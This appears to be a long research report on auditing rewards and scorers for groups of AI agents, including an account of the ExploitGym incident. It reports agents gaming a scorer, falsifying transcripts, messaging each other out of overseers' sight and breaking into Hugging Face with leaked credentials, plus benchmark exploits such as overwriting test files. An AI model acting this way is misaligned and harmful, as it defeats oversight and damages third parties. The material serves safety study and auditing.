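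A warning from the designer may be stronger. Papadopoulos and colleagues found that a brief caution in an agent's own instructions made it nearly immune to self-spreading ideas. They didn't test the caution against cheats that a scorer has already accepted, which spread without persuasion and come with evidence that they work.

Vaid also replaced the automatic labels with an AI reviewer that read the code. The reviewer's decisions were almost always right, and it approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but the rejected code stayed where other agents could read it. Of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat, nearly always labelled "rejected", 59 (34%) went on to cheat, close to the 33% in the first round of the ordinary teams. Vaid lists no comparison group that saw an empty record under the same reviewer, so it isn't clear how many of the 59 would have cheated anyway.

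In Hu and colleagues' theory, a verifier withholds the submissions it rejects. If it accepts hacks with probability a_H and other passing submissions with probability a_N, R becomes R·a_H/a_N. When R is 3.4, the verifier must accept hacks less than about 29% as often as other passing submissions to stop hacks from growing. It can miss some hacks, but rejecting honest submissions raises a_H/a_N.

In these experiments, hacks came from the Qwen source's plans, and separate verifiers blocked most of them. When the planner and coder received a verifier's objections and tried again, every verifier reduced the share of hacks in the final answers, in several cases to almost none. Even the most accurate verifiers rejected some genuine solutions, and most accepted more hacks when they could see that the tests had passed. Asking coders to review their own work also reduced hacks for every model, but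 most models still produced some.

Vaid recommends labelling work "accepted" only after it passes hidden tests. Zhong and colleagues found that hiding the tests from agents cut successful cheating to near zero, though the agents also solved fewer ordinary problems. For Vaid's task, the hidden tests would have to include the faulty test's input with the correct answer. Otherwise, a program that is wrong only on that input would pass, and the next agent would again see a cheat recorded as accepted.

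## The ExploitGym agents and the scorer they misunderstood

In July 2026, more than a thousand agents at OpenAI misunderstood their scorer, unlike Vaid's agents, which knew what theirs accepted. The OpenAI agents expected a check that did not exist, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

### What OpenAI wanted to measure

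The agents were working on ExploitGym, a test of whether an AI agent can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Each task specifies a flaw in a target program, which the agent must use to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves the attack worked. The best system in *ExploitGym* (2026), the paper that introduced the test, solved 157 tasks within two hours. OpenAI runs such tests to find out what a model can do before deciding which safeguards it needs. OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes the goal as measuring whether a model can exploit the specified flaw, rather than get the answer another way.

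OpenAI intended each agent to work alone, without internet access. But it launched tens of thousands of agents at once, all with access to the same service for installing software, and some found that they could leave messages for each other there. Between July 8 and July 13, about 1,200 agents used the service to send more than 70,000 messages and files.

These figures come from Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They found about 95% of the agents involved in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI didn't plan to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model.

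### Tasks without a solution

Many of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. The agent that started the board, for example, had to exploit a flaw that affected only data the target program throws away. ExploitGym's developers estimate that the specified flaw cannot yield the flag in 30% to 40% of tasks. OpenAI found that no model had produced a correct answer for 198 of the 898 tasks (22%). Both figures could be right, because models may have obtained some flags without using the specified flaw.

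The 198 unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. By these figures, agents were about 47 times as likely to discuss an unsolved task as one that some model had solved.

Working harder can improve an agent's chance of passing a solvable task, but not an impossible one. Stopping also earns nothing, so on an impossible task even a 1% chance of fooling the scorer is better than continuing to work or giving up. A larger budget gives the agent more time to look for a way to fool it. OpenAI gave some agents enough budget to run for days, and found that agents allowed to reason for longer were more likely to join the board.

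The runs were an evaluation, so the scores were not used to train the agents. Their tendency to pursue a passing score must have come from earlier training or from the instructions.

### The check that did not exist

Within hours of the first message, the agents had worked out how ExploitGym generates its flags, so they could produce the flag for any task without attacking the target program. They had also found the ExploitGym paper online and concluded from it that a correct flag would not be enough.

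| | Correct flag | Use of the specified flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Stated objective | Required | Required |
| Scorer that OpenAI ran | Checked | Not checked |
| Believed scorer | Checked | Checked by a model that reads the transcript |

The agents had good reason to believe this, because their instructions also warned that they would fail if they used any other approach. But Wijk and colleagues understand that OpenAI never implemented the second check, which OpenAI confirms. An agent could have passed by submitting the flag it had already worked out.

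The scorer the agents believed in was closer to the stated objective than the real one. Expecting it might have kept an agent honest on a solvable task, but no honest transcript could pass on an impossible one, so the agents looked for ways to make a dishonest transcript look right. They expected the scorer to search the transcript for the first place the flag appeared, so they called an agent that had already seen its flag "poisoned" and sometimes warned newcomers not to look.

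The agents tried to replace the target programs with easier ones, falsify the records of their own actions and interfere with the grading. Wijk and colleagues believe these efforts made up most of the activity on the board from the evening of July 9 until the attack on Hugging Face began. By July 13, the agents had not found a general way past the scorer they imagined. About 7% of the transcripts contained falsified output, all of it in small tests that were easy to spot. However, OpenAI maintains in its technical report that no attempt it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors ultimately see. The two accounts are hard to reconcile unless those logs are different from the ones OpenAI gave the investigators.

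The 1,200 agents shared information but didn't discover their mistake, because each agent's run ended when it submitted its answer and it couldn't report back whether it had passed. The agents could rely only on a published description of a scorer and each other's confidence in it. Some left programs running to send information about the scoring after they had finished. The most successful of these programs revealed part of the command that started the scorer. Wijk and colleagues did not investigate in detail what the agents finally submitted, so it isn't clear how many passed anyway.

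### Why the agents attacked Hugging Face

On July 10, an agent found working Hugging Face credentials on the public internet and posted them to the board. Over the next three days, agents broke into parts of the company's systems and copied some private data.

Soon after OpenAI disclosed its role, Willison (2026) described the break-in on his blog as an attempt to cheat by stealing the answers. Wijk and colleagues' evidence suggests that the agents were more concerned with the scorer. They had AI agents label the motives, allowing several per agent, in the transcripts of 100 agents that joined the attack during its peak hour for recruitment.

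| Motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Task solutions or other agents' transcripts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping peers | 21 |

The scorer was the main motive for about 60 of the 100, and solutions or transcripts for about 30. Wijk and colleagues didn't have time to check these labels in detail. The two motives overlap, because an agent might want another agent's transcript to learn about the scoring. Many agents had no clear plan and hoped to find something useful.

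The agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task. One noted this, then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% joined, though some perhaps only briefly. This is consistent with the controlled experiments on how cheating spreads, but there was no comparison group of agents with the same tasks but without the board. A few agents refused to take part. Wijk and colleagues found between three and six that considered alerting a human, and none that tried.

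### Giving up a score to help the others

OpenAI scored each agent on its own task. In the pot game, an agent that receives only its own payoff lets the others do the work. By the same logic, we would expect an ExploitGym agent to take what it needed from the board and leave risky experiments to others. Wijk and colleagues noticed no such free-riding.

Some agents volunteered for experiments that could ruin their own results. Several tried to bring down their own target program to see whether an easier version would replace it. If the experiment failed, the agent would have nothing left to attack and would almost certainly fail its task. Another agent agreed to test a way of resetting its environment, and its run ended immediately. The others then warned everyone not to repeat the test.

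The agents' written reasoning suggests several explanations, one of which is that the agents making the sacrifice seemed to have little to lose. Long-running agents tried to recruit volunteers with little budget left. "Poisoned" agents also believed that they could no longer pass. One of them still had a very large budget and hesitated, but then reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." Because the check it was relying on did not exist, it could still have passed by submitting a correct flag, so it was risking far more than it thought.

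Other agents also applied pressure. One volunteer promised to run an experiment and then tried to put it off for two hours. A recruiter told the volunteer that it had no score left to lose, that the information would save hundreds of others and that it should keep its promise. The volunteer appears to have gone ahead.

Having little to lose and being under pressure don't fully explain this behaviour. An agent that expects to score zero whatever it does has less reason to refuse to help, but still has no reason of its own to do so. Wijk and colleagues found that many agents described helping their "peers" or the "collective" as worthwhile in itself. One agent left a program to report on the scorer, noting that it would never see the results itself.

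In a group this large, an agent that cares even slightly about the others can have reason to sacrifice its own score. Suppose an agent has a 5% chance of passing and could try an experiment that would end its run but raise each of 300 other agents' chances by one percentage point. That would add three expected passes among the others, so the agent should volunteer if it values another agent's pass at more than a sixtieth of its own. With only three other agents, it would have to value their passes more than its own.

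Some agents still put their own task first. The agent that first proposed leaving programs behind to report on the scorer deleted its own programs minutes before submitting, because it judged the risk to its result too high.

The agents' concern for their peers may have come from training. An OpenAI researcher told the investigators that the company had trained the agents to collaborate in certain cases. OpenAI believes their unauthorised communication grew out of this training, in which working together was beneficial. If so, the agents carried the habit into a test that scored them separately. A designer who looked only at that test's scoring rule would not have predicted this behaviour.

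### Limits of the investigation

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. OpenAI set the period they could investigate, June 26 to July 13, and nearly all the transcripts they reviewed date from July 7 or later. The investigation therefore left out the message boards that agents had used during training since May, and what happened after July 13, when agents broke into more of OpenAI's own systems. It also didn't cover how the behaviour arose in training. The investigators could not run the research model themselves.

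OpenAI could redact any non-public information and allowed only 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, so the report paraphrases the rest. Wijk and colleagues say OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where the report notes it. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI. They also acknowledge that they made some decisions about the text partly to avoid discouraging companies from inviting outside investigators in future.

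The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long, and relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them, although the same model had taken part in the attack. It made errors that they didn't catch for some time, and they can't rule out that it misled them deliberately. The message count comes from the board's own records, but the estimate of 700 attackers and the figures on motives depend on the model's reading of the transcripts. Even a correct reading shows only the reasons agents wrote down, which may not be what caused their behaviour.

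### OpenAI's explanation

*The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) identifies four patterns: reward hacking, persistence on tasks that seemed impossible, unauthorised communication, and agents adopting goals from one another. OpenAI agrees with the investigators that unsolved tasks drove much of the activity, that the agents misunderstood the scorer, and that they influenced each other. It calls their reasoning about the scorer a "failed metagame" because it did nothing to improve their scores. This agreement isn't fully independent, since OpenAI's report drew partly on the investigation. OpenAI presents the search for solutions as a main driver of the attack, while Wijk and colleagues give more weight to the search for information about the scorer.

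OpenAI also reports evidence from training, which the investigators could not examine. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It gained access to the original, copied it and received a high reward. In another, an agent had to give a social media post a particular time, but the site had no way to set one. It took control of the underlying system, changed the time and was also rewarded. OpenAI found that this kind of behaviour became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model. No outside group has published a check of this account, but if it is right, training had already taught the model to look beyond the task for a way to pass.

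The scorer and the impossible tasks don't fully explain the agents' behavior. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI ran ExploitGym with the instructions and software from its public products. The model's tendency to break into systems outside the task could then fall by a factor of more than 100.

OpenAI now plans to reward agents for correctly identifying a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. This would give an agent with an impossible task a reason to be honest. But the reward has to depend on whether the task is broken. If an agent earned 0.3 points for stopping on any task and 1 point for solving it, it would score higher on average by giving up whenever its chance of success was below 30%. To avoid this, OpenAI would need to know which tasks have a solution, ideally by testing them before any agent starts.

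## Published methods for checking rewards and scorers

OpenAI's plan to reward agents for stopping honestly depends on knowing which tasks have a solution. A year before the ExploitGym incident, *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) recommended that developers show that tasks are solvable by writing a program that solves them automatically. Its checklist is for benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks that developers use to compare agents. Other researchers have published ways to check a reward, compare two rewards, and monitor a system after its release. Nearly all of these methods assume a single agent.

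### Valid tasks and valid verdicts

The Agentic Benchmark Checklist assesses the validity of tasks and verdicts separately. A task is valid if agents with the ability the developers want to measure can complete it and other agents can't. A verdict is valid if the scorer reports success only for completed tasks, and for all of them. ExploitGym, as OpenAI ran it, met neither condition because many tasks were impossible and the scorer checked only the flag.

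To make tasks valid, developers should fix the versions of the tools, clear leftover data before each task and keep the answers where agents can't reach them. They should also check trial runs for odd results. If agents keep failing easy tasks, those tasks may be impossible, and if they succeed only on difficult ones, those may have a shortcut. The checks on verdicts depend on the kind of scorer. For example, people should verify software tests by hand, and there should be evidence that an AI judge agrees with human judges and gives consistent verdicts. The third part of the checklist covers reporting, including how much known faults distort the results.

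Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten popular benchmarks. Seven had invalid tasks, seven had invalid verdicts, and all ten had shortcomings in their reporting.

| Benchmark | Fault | Effect on scores |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench (airline tasks) | An agent passes the deliberately impossible tasks if it changes nothing | An agent that does nothing passes 38% of tasks |
| SWE-Lancer | Agents can overwrite the test files | An agent can score 100% without solving a task |
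| KernelBench | Random tests vary the numbers in the data but not its shape or memory layout | Correctness overstated by about 31 percentage points |
| WebArena | The scorer ignores irrelevant extra text, and an AI judge accepts some empty answers | Performance overstated by 1.4% to 5.2% |
| OSWorld (Chrome tasks) | 13 of 46 tasks broke when websites changed | One agent's performance understated by 28 percentage points |

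In τ-bench, a customer may ask for a ticket change that the rules forbid, and the agent should refuse. The scorer checks only whether the booking stayed the same, so an agent that does nothing also passes. One such agent beat an agent based on GPT-4o, which passed 35% of tasks. In SWE-Lancer, the tests were in a password-protected archive, but an agent could list and overwrite the files without the password, replacing every test with one that always passes.

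The checklist also helped Zhu and colleagues repair CVE-Bench, a benchmark in which agents attack websites. For one type of attack, the scorer searched the database log for the command SLEEP, which attackers use to make a database pause. An agent could pass by writing the word anywhere in its query, even if the database never ran it, which inflated scores by 32.5 percentage points. For another type, agents passed so consistently in trial runs that the team suspected a bug. The team found that agents could reach the target server directly from inside the test network.

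A scorer can also reject good work. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of real software problems, has tests that accept some wrong solutions and reject some correct ones. Zhu and colleagues cite earlier research in which agents passed 5.2% of its tasks without a correct solution. OpenAI audited 138 of the problems in February 2026, and according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), at least 59.4% of them had tests that reject correct solutions. OpenAI had chosen problems that models often failed, so this rate doesn't apply to the whole set. But the 138 problems make up 27.6% of the set, so at least 16% of all the problems have such tests. If agents worked on these problems with a shared record, cheats could spread as they did in Vaid's experiments.

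Developers can apply the checklist to their own work. *Automating ML for Science* (2026), for example, introduces a benchmark for agents that improve scientific models. A separate agent calculates the scores on data that the working agent never sees. Another agent checks each run for attempts to game the evaluation, and the developers compared its judgements with human judgements. They say the main remaining gap is the lack of a comparison with human researchers.

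A more basic omission for a society of agents is that the checklist covers isolating agents from the answers but not from each other. An ExploitGym audit that followed it could have caught the impossible tasks but missed the shared service through which the agents exchanged messages. The checklist also calls for measures of statistical significance, and the usual ones assume that runs are independent. If agents share their discoveries, a thousand runs may provide little more evidence about a model's ability than a few.

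### Ranking outcomes as people do

A scorer can record each event correctly while the reward gives those events the wrong weights. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) developed eight sanity checks for such faults and tried them on published rewards for self-driving cars. Failing any of the first four shows a problem with the reward, while failing any of the last four is a warning that there may be one.

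| Check | Sign of trouble |
|---|---|
| 1. Unsafe reward shaping | The reward includes guidance on how to behave, with no guarantee that this is safe |
| 2. Preference order | People agree that one outcome is better, but the reward ranks it lower |
| 3. Risk tolerance | The reward favours gambles that people would refuse |
| 4. Learnable loopholes | Trained agents behave badly in a way that the reward encourages |
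| 5. Missing attributes | The reward ignores an outcome that matters |
| 6. Redundant attributes | Two parts of the reward measure the same outcome |
| 7. Trial-and-error design | The designers tuned the reward until their agents performed well |
| 8. Incomplete description | The designers haven't written down the whole problem, such as when a run ends |

The second check needs only two outcomes that people would rank without hesitation. Knox and colleagues compared a car that stays parked with one that drives half of its route and then crashes. One of the rewards they tested comes from the paper that introduced CARLA, an open driving simulator:

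r = Δd + 0.05Δv − 0.00002Δc − 2Δs − 2Δo.

Each Δ is the change from one step to the next. The variable d is the distance covered towards the goal in metres, v is the speed in km/h, and c is the collision damage, from 0 to 1. The variable s is the share of the car on the pavement, and o is the share in the opposite lane.

On a 1 km route, a car that reaches 60 km/h, leaves its lane after 500 metres and is wrecked earns 500 + 3 − 0.00002 − 2, or about 501. The parked car earns 0. The reward therefore ranks the crash far above staying parked, because total destruction of the car costs less than a millimetre of progress is worth. Seven of the nine rewards that Knox and colleagues could test this way ranked the crash higher. (One of the seven came from a racing video game, where crashing matters less.)

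The third check looks more closely at the two rewards that passed. It adds a successful trip and asks how likely success must be before the reward favours driving over staying parked. If p is that probability and G is the total reward for an outcome, then

G(parked) = p·G(success) + (1 − p)·G(crash).

In a task about crossing a junction, the total reward was −1 for waiting, 0.8 for success and −10.1 for a crash. Driving and waiting therefore have the same expected reward when the probability of success, p, is about 0.83, or five successful trips for every crash. Each trip is only about 20 metres, so the break-even rate is about one crash every 110 metres. For the stricter of the two rewards, it is about one crash per kilometre. Knox and colleagues estimate that this is 2,000 times the crash rate of drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17.

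By the same equation, the CARLA reward would need a crash penalty of about a million points to favour driving only when crashes are at least 1,000 km apart. A learner that faces such a penalty from the start might never leave the parking space, because it drives so badly that staying parked would earn a higher reward, and so it would never improve. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a competent driver, or raising the penalty during training until it reaches its proper value.

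Knox and colleagues also found that 13 of the 19 papers in their survey used reward shaping. One reward penalised every lane change, even one that would take the car away from a pedestrian. Eight papers described how the rewards were designed, and all eight reported trial and error. This may explain why they found no catastrophic loopholes in the trained cars, since designers would have noticed them and adjusted the reward. The adjusted reward may still fail with a different learning method or after longer training.

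These calculations depend on assumed speeds and route lengths, but Knox and colleagues publish each assumption and expect that changing them wouldn't alter the general result. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a later survey, found no other comprehensive framework for validating rewards. It also objects that some of the checks are impractical to do by hand, since nobody can list every undesirable behaviour that a driving reward might encourage.

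In a society, a reward can pass the preference check and still produce the outcome that people rank last. When each agent in the pot game receives its own payoff, its reward is higher if everyone works than if everyone rests. This matches people's preference, yet all the agents rest. The conflict appears only when comparing outcomes that differ in a single agent's action. If one agent rests while the other three work, its payoff rises from 2 to 2.25, but the society score falls from 8 to 6. An auditor would therefore have to make such comparisons for each agent's reward.

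Even a reward that ranks every pair of outcomes as the designer does isn't enough in the game with the prize of 12. Rewarding each agent with the society score achieves this match, but everyone resting is still an equilibrium. To catch this problem, an auditor has to find the equilibria where the agents could get stuck.

*ARCANE* (Masters, Grześkiewicz and Albrecht, 2026) applies the ranking test to a team. A manager agent questions the person who wants the work done, then writes a human-readable, weighted list of criteria to guide the worker agents. The list counts as aligned if it ranks any two possible team outputs in the same order as that person would. The written criteria make the team's score easier to inspect, but they apply to the finished output and don't determine how much credit each worker deserves.

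### Measuring the distance between two rewards

Comparing two rewards on a few outcomes can reveal a fault, but it can't show that they agree everywhere. The numerical difference between them is also a poor guide to whether they rank outcomes the same way. Doubling a reward changes its values without changing any ranking, and a very small reward is almost equal to its negative even though the two rank outcomes in opposite orders.

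*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) introduced a distance called EPIC that allows for this and doesn't require training an agent. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, developed a family of distances with stronger guarantees. A typical member is

d(R₁, R₂) = ‖ c(R₁)/‖c(R₁)‖ − c(R₂)/‖c(R₂)‖ ‖,

where the double bars measure the size of a reward over all possible steps. The function c first removes differences that can't affect how a reward ranks policies, such as potential-based shaping. Dividing by the size then removes differences of scale, and the distance is whatever difference remains. It is zero exactly when the two rewards rank all policies in the same order. EPIC also removes shaping, then takes the correlation ρ between the two results and computes √((1 − ρ)/2), which runs from 0 for equivalent rewards to 1 for opposite ones.

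A small STARC distance limits the damage from optimising the wrong reward. Suppose a designer replaces policy π₁ with a policy π₂ that scores at least as well under R₂. Then

J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U·(max J₁ − min J₁)·d(R₁, R₂),

where J₁ is the expected total under R₁, its maximum and minimum are taken over all policies, and U is a constant for the environment. Skalse and colleagues prove that EPIC gives no guarantee of this form. They also compared 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random worlds. The correlation between distance and actual loss was 0.856 for a STARC distance and 0.778 for EPIC.

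Estimates are less reliable in larger environments. In a simulated task of reaching for a target, Skalse and colleagues estimated a distance of about 0.9 between two equivalent rewards and 1.7 between two opposite ones. The estimates ranked the candidate rewards in the expected order, but an auditor couldn't use them to certify that a reward was close enough. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) describes another problem with EPIC, which is that it evaluates learned rewards in situations outside their training data, where the reward values are inaccurate.

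Computing a distance also requires two rewards that are already expressed as numbers. A stated objective is written in words, so designers can't use a distance to check whether a reward expresses it. They can use one to check whether a revision changed a reward more than they intended, or to compare a language model's reward code with an expert's.

Two rewards that are close in this sense can lead a society to opposite equilibria. Suppose each worker in the four-agent pot game adds 3.9 to the pot in one version and 4.1 in another, at a cost of 1 in both. Working changes an agent's own payoff by −0.025 in the first version and by +0.025 in the second. Across all 16 combinations of working and resting, the two versions of an agent's reward have a correlation of 0.9996, so their EPIC distance is only 0.014. A single controller that chose all four actions to maximise one agent's reward would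 lose 0.025 by using the wrong version. But when each agent chooses for itself, nobody works in the first version and each agent gets 0, while everybody works in the second and each gets 3.1.

An auditor would detect the reversal by calculating the distance for one agent while holding the others' actions fixed. The result would be 1, the maximum, but it would be 1 no matter how little was at stake. In many games, the result also depends on which actions the auditor assumes for the others. Another problem is that the distance ignores scale. If a designer averages rewards across a team, as OpenAI Five's designers did, multiplying one agent's reward by ten changes everyone's incentives, but the distance between that agent's old and new rewards is zero.

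Skalse and colleagues leave societies of agents to future work. The closest existing tool seems to be a distance between whole games, which *Equilibrium-Invariant Embedding, Metric Space, and Fundamental Set of 2×2 Normal-Form Games* (2023) defines using all players' payoffs. It applies to games that a payoff table can fully describe, but even a single move by ten agents with five options each would need a table with nearly ten million entries per agent. *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) handles games that unfold over many steps, but its purpose is to identify which sets of rewards could explain observed equilibrium behaviour.

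### Keeping records after deployment

All these checks examine a system as it stands on one day. Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning*, propose a document that its owners keep revising for as long as the system is in use. It has six sections:

1. System details: who runs the system, and from when.
2. Optimisation intent: what it is for, and which measures the reward includes.
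3. Institutional interface: whom it affects, and how they can contest its decisions.
4. Implementation: how the designers built the reward and chose the weights of its terms.
5. Evaluation: how they tested the system, and how far those tests apply to real use.
6. System maintenance: when they will review the report, and what they have changed so far.

The second section also covers oversight metrics, which people should watch even though they aren't part of the reward. The designers have to explain why these metrics matter and why the reward leaves them out. In the fishing village, the total catch would be the performance metric and the fish stock an oversight metric.

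Gilbert and colleagues argue that a report has to change because the system changes its surroundings. They describe how navigation software that sent drivers along a shortcut helped congest suburban roads in Los Gatos, California. Testing the software's predictions beforehand would not have revealed the effect of many drivers following them. The last section of the report therefore lists triggers, which are events that require a review even if none is due, and includes a changelog with the reason for each change.

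The village could set a trigger that goes off in any month when fewer than 50 tons of fish remain after the catch. If one fisher takes 20 tons from a full lake while the others take 10 each, 40 tons remain and the trigger goes off in the first month. In the village that fishes responsibly until December and then empties the lake, it goes off only after the fish are gone. A trigger can limit a gradual decline, but it can't protect against a final move that can't be undone.

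The evidence for Reward Reports consists of examples. The main one covers BlenderBot 3, a Meta chatbot that learned from user feedback, and raises questions such as which outputs would make the designers take the chatbot offline. The example shows how a Reward Report works, but not that keeping one prevents failures.

Each report describes one system and treats everything else as its surroundings. If another company's agent joins the same market, the report doesn't include that agent's reward, even though that reward affects what the first agent learns to do. In Keppo and colleagues' market, prices fell when the number of sellers rose from three to five, although no reward changed. When an agent joins a society, leaves it or is retrained, that should therefore trigger a review of the other agents too.

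### Gaps that testing can't close

Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Reality Is the Final Verifier*, explain why no amount of checking before release can guarantee that a system will do what people want. They distinguish between a requirement gap, which separates what people want from what they wrote down, and a model gap, which separates the conditions the designers assumed from those the system encounters.

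In the main example, an agent had to speed up a program that stores values and returns them on request. The agent's version ran six times faster and passed every test, but it stored nothing. The test values were predictable, so it recalculated them instead. The written requirements left out the obvious point that the program must keep whatever its users give it. This omission is a requirement gap, and the predictable test values are a model gap. Realistic test values would have exposed this trick, but the requirement would still have been missing.

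A scorer may also fail to enforce the requirements its designers wrote down. In principle, designers can eliminate this fault by proving mathematically that the program meets those requirements under the assumed conditions. Krentsel and colleagues argue that nobody can certify that the other two gaps are closed, because people often recognise a requirement only after something has violated it, and the world keeps changing after the tests end. They recommend using evidence from deployment to revise the requirements, the assumptions and the scorer, with people making the important judgements. Adding AI reviewers doesn't remove the risk if they all work from the same incomplete requirements.

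In a society of AI agents, each agent's environment includes the other agents, so a test against fixed copies of them goes out of date once those agents learn something new.

An auditor can use the methods described here to examine a task, a verdict, a reward or a single deployed system, but none of them covers a whole society. The auditor also has to check separately how the society score is divided, which equilibria the rewards allow, and what agents can learn from each other about the scorer.

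## An audit checklist for a society of agents, worked through

The checklist below combines those methods with tests of how agents affect each other. It is new, but it draws on published tests and documented failures, and its checks are in the order an auditor would use them. Nobody has yet tested the whole checklist. An invented delivery market shows how the tests work and how a repair can create a new fault.

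### The delivery market

Ten courier agents serve a city of ten districts. The designer's stated objective is "prompt service to all ten districts". The society score is the number of deliveries the couriers' scanners record in a day, and each courier's reward is the number its own scanner records.

Each courier works 12 hours a day. A delivery takes one hour in the eight near districts and three hours in the two far ones. Every day, 15 orders come from each near district and five from each far one. A scanner records a delivery whenever a parcel changes hands, so two couriers who meet and swap parcels record one delivery each. A swap takes 45 minutes, and they can swap the same parcels again.

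| Society | Each courier's day | Recorded deliveries | Parcels that reach customers | Districts served |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 near deliveries, 1 far | 100 | 100 | 10 |
| B | 12 near deliveries | 120 | 120 | 8 |
| C | 9 near deliveries, 4 swaps | 130 | 90 | 8 |

The score ranks C first, then B, then A. The objective ranks A first because only A serves every district. It ranks B above C because B brings customers in the same eight districts 30 more parcels.

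### Before the society runs

| Question | Test | Sign of a gap | Case that shows the need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the score rank outcomes as the objective does? | Rank sample outcomes by the objective alone, then look at their scores | Two outcomes change places | The Stability Score ranked a failed society above a successful one |
| Can every term vary, and does every part of the objective have one? | Work out each term's highest and lowest possible values | A constant, cap, clip or missing term | The Stability Score's survival term could never exceed a third |
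| Does an agent gain by helping? | Compute how a helpful act changes the helper's reward and the society score | The helper gains nothing or loses | Agents withheld information when sharing earned them nothing |
| Does breaking a rule pay? | Subtract the expected penalty from the gain | The result is positive | Theft in Emergence World paid for energy |
| Can an honest agent succeed? | Write a program that completes each task | No honest program can | Many ExploitGym tasks were impossible |
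| How often is the scorer wrong? | Check samples of its passes and its failures by hand | False passes or false failures | An agent that did nothing passed 38% of one benchmark's tasks |

The auditor should rank the sample outcomes before seeing any scores, because a high score can make an outcome look better than it is. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, turn the comparison into a number. They take each pair of outcomes that a person has ranked and check whether the reward ranks it the same way. If P pairs agree, Q pairs disagree, X pairs are tied only under the reward and Y pairs only in the person's ranking, their coefficient is

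σ = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y)).

The coefficient σ runs from 1 when the two orderings match to −1 when one is the reverse of the other. In the delivery market all three pairs disagree, so σ is −1. In a study of 11 practitioners, access to the coefficient raised their success rate in choosing rewards that trained good agents by 41%. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025) reports that, in a racing game, the coefficient reliably predicted people's preferences among trained agents only when it was calculated from enough comparisons.

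The market's score has only one term, and that term can vary. The score has no term for "prompt", so a parcel that arrives a week late counts as much as one that arrives within the hour. It also has no term for "all ten districts".

The helpful act here is a trip to a far district. A courier that makes one gives up three near deliveries, so its own reward and the society score both fall by 2. The designer has to change the society score first, because even a perfect division of the current score would discourage the trip. If the society score had risen while the courier's reward fell, the designer would need to divide the score differently. The same calculation applies to harmful acts. In the simulated company that Yadav and colleagues built, an agent that sent a colleague false information received no penalty, because the penalty was given to the colleague who used it.

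Suppose the designer forbids swaps, checks one swap in 50 and fines the courier 5 points when it finds one. In three hours a courier can make four swaps instead of three deliveries, so each swap gains it 0.25 points. The expected fine is 0.10, which leaves a profit of 0.15. The designer would have to check more than one swap in 20 to remove it. In the public goods game of *Internal vs. External*, an agent that keeps its tokens while five others contribute everything ends the round with 22.5 tokens instead of 15. At 3 tokens a punishment, free-riding still pays after two punishments but not after three. (A positive price doesn't prove that agents will break the rule.)

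The day's orders would take 150 hours to deliver, 120 in the near districts and 30 in the far ones, but the ten couriers have only 120 hours between them. An honest society therefore cannot deliver everything that day, and a target of full same-day delivery would put the couriers in the same position as the ExploitGym agents. The designer has to add three couriers or decide which orders can wait.

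To measure the scorer's errors, the auditor can have two scripted couriers swap a parcel and see whether the scanner records it. In society C, 40 of 130 records are false passes. A sample of recorded deliveries would reveal them, but to find deliveries the scanner missed, the auditor must also sample parcels with no record. Vaid similarly checked the program that detected cheating. Language-model readers who didn't know the experimental condition reviewed every submission the program flagged and a random tenth of the rest. Only 78% of the flags were correct in the first experiment, but after a revision, at least 99.4% were correct in the next six.

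### While the society runs

| Question | Test | Sign of a gap | Case that shows the need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can one agent gain by changing its own behaviour? | Optimise one agent while the others stay fixed | It gains and the society loses | A fisher gained by taking 20 tons when the others took 10 |
| Can a group gain together? | Optimise several agents jointly | They gain and the society loses | Two allies in Cleanup took most of the apples |
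| Do the rules survive a change in the world? | Change one parameter and keep the rules | Welfare falls, whatever the score does | An evolved constitution went from best to worst when contributing began to destroy value |
| What do agents think the scorer checks? | Ask them, and compare their answers with the code | The answers and the code differ | ExploitGym agents prepared for a check that did not exist |
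| What graded work can agents see? | List every record, label and message that each agent can read | The list includes a cheat that the scorer accepted | Accepted cheats spread through teams of coding agents |
| Does an independent measure support the score? | Keep one welfare measure out of all training, selection and tuning | The score rises but the measure doesn't | A model's total reward rose while its accuracy fell |

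### Letting one agent deviate

Once the other agents are fixed, the remaining agent faces an ordinary single-agent problem, because the others are part of its environment. *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search* (2020) uses this to test programs for a seven-player board game. It trains one player against fixed copies of the others and measures how well that player does. The result is a lower bound on how well a deviating player could do, since a better learner might find a more profitable deviation. *Mean-Field Diffuser* (2026) trains three deviators, each by a different method, and takes the most successful one, which gives a tighter lower bound.

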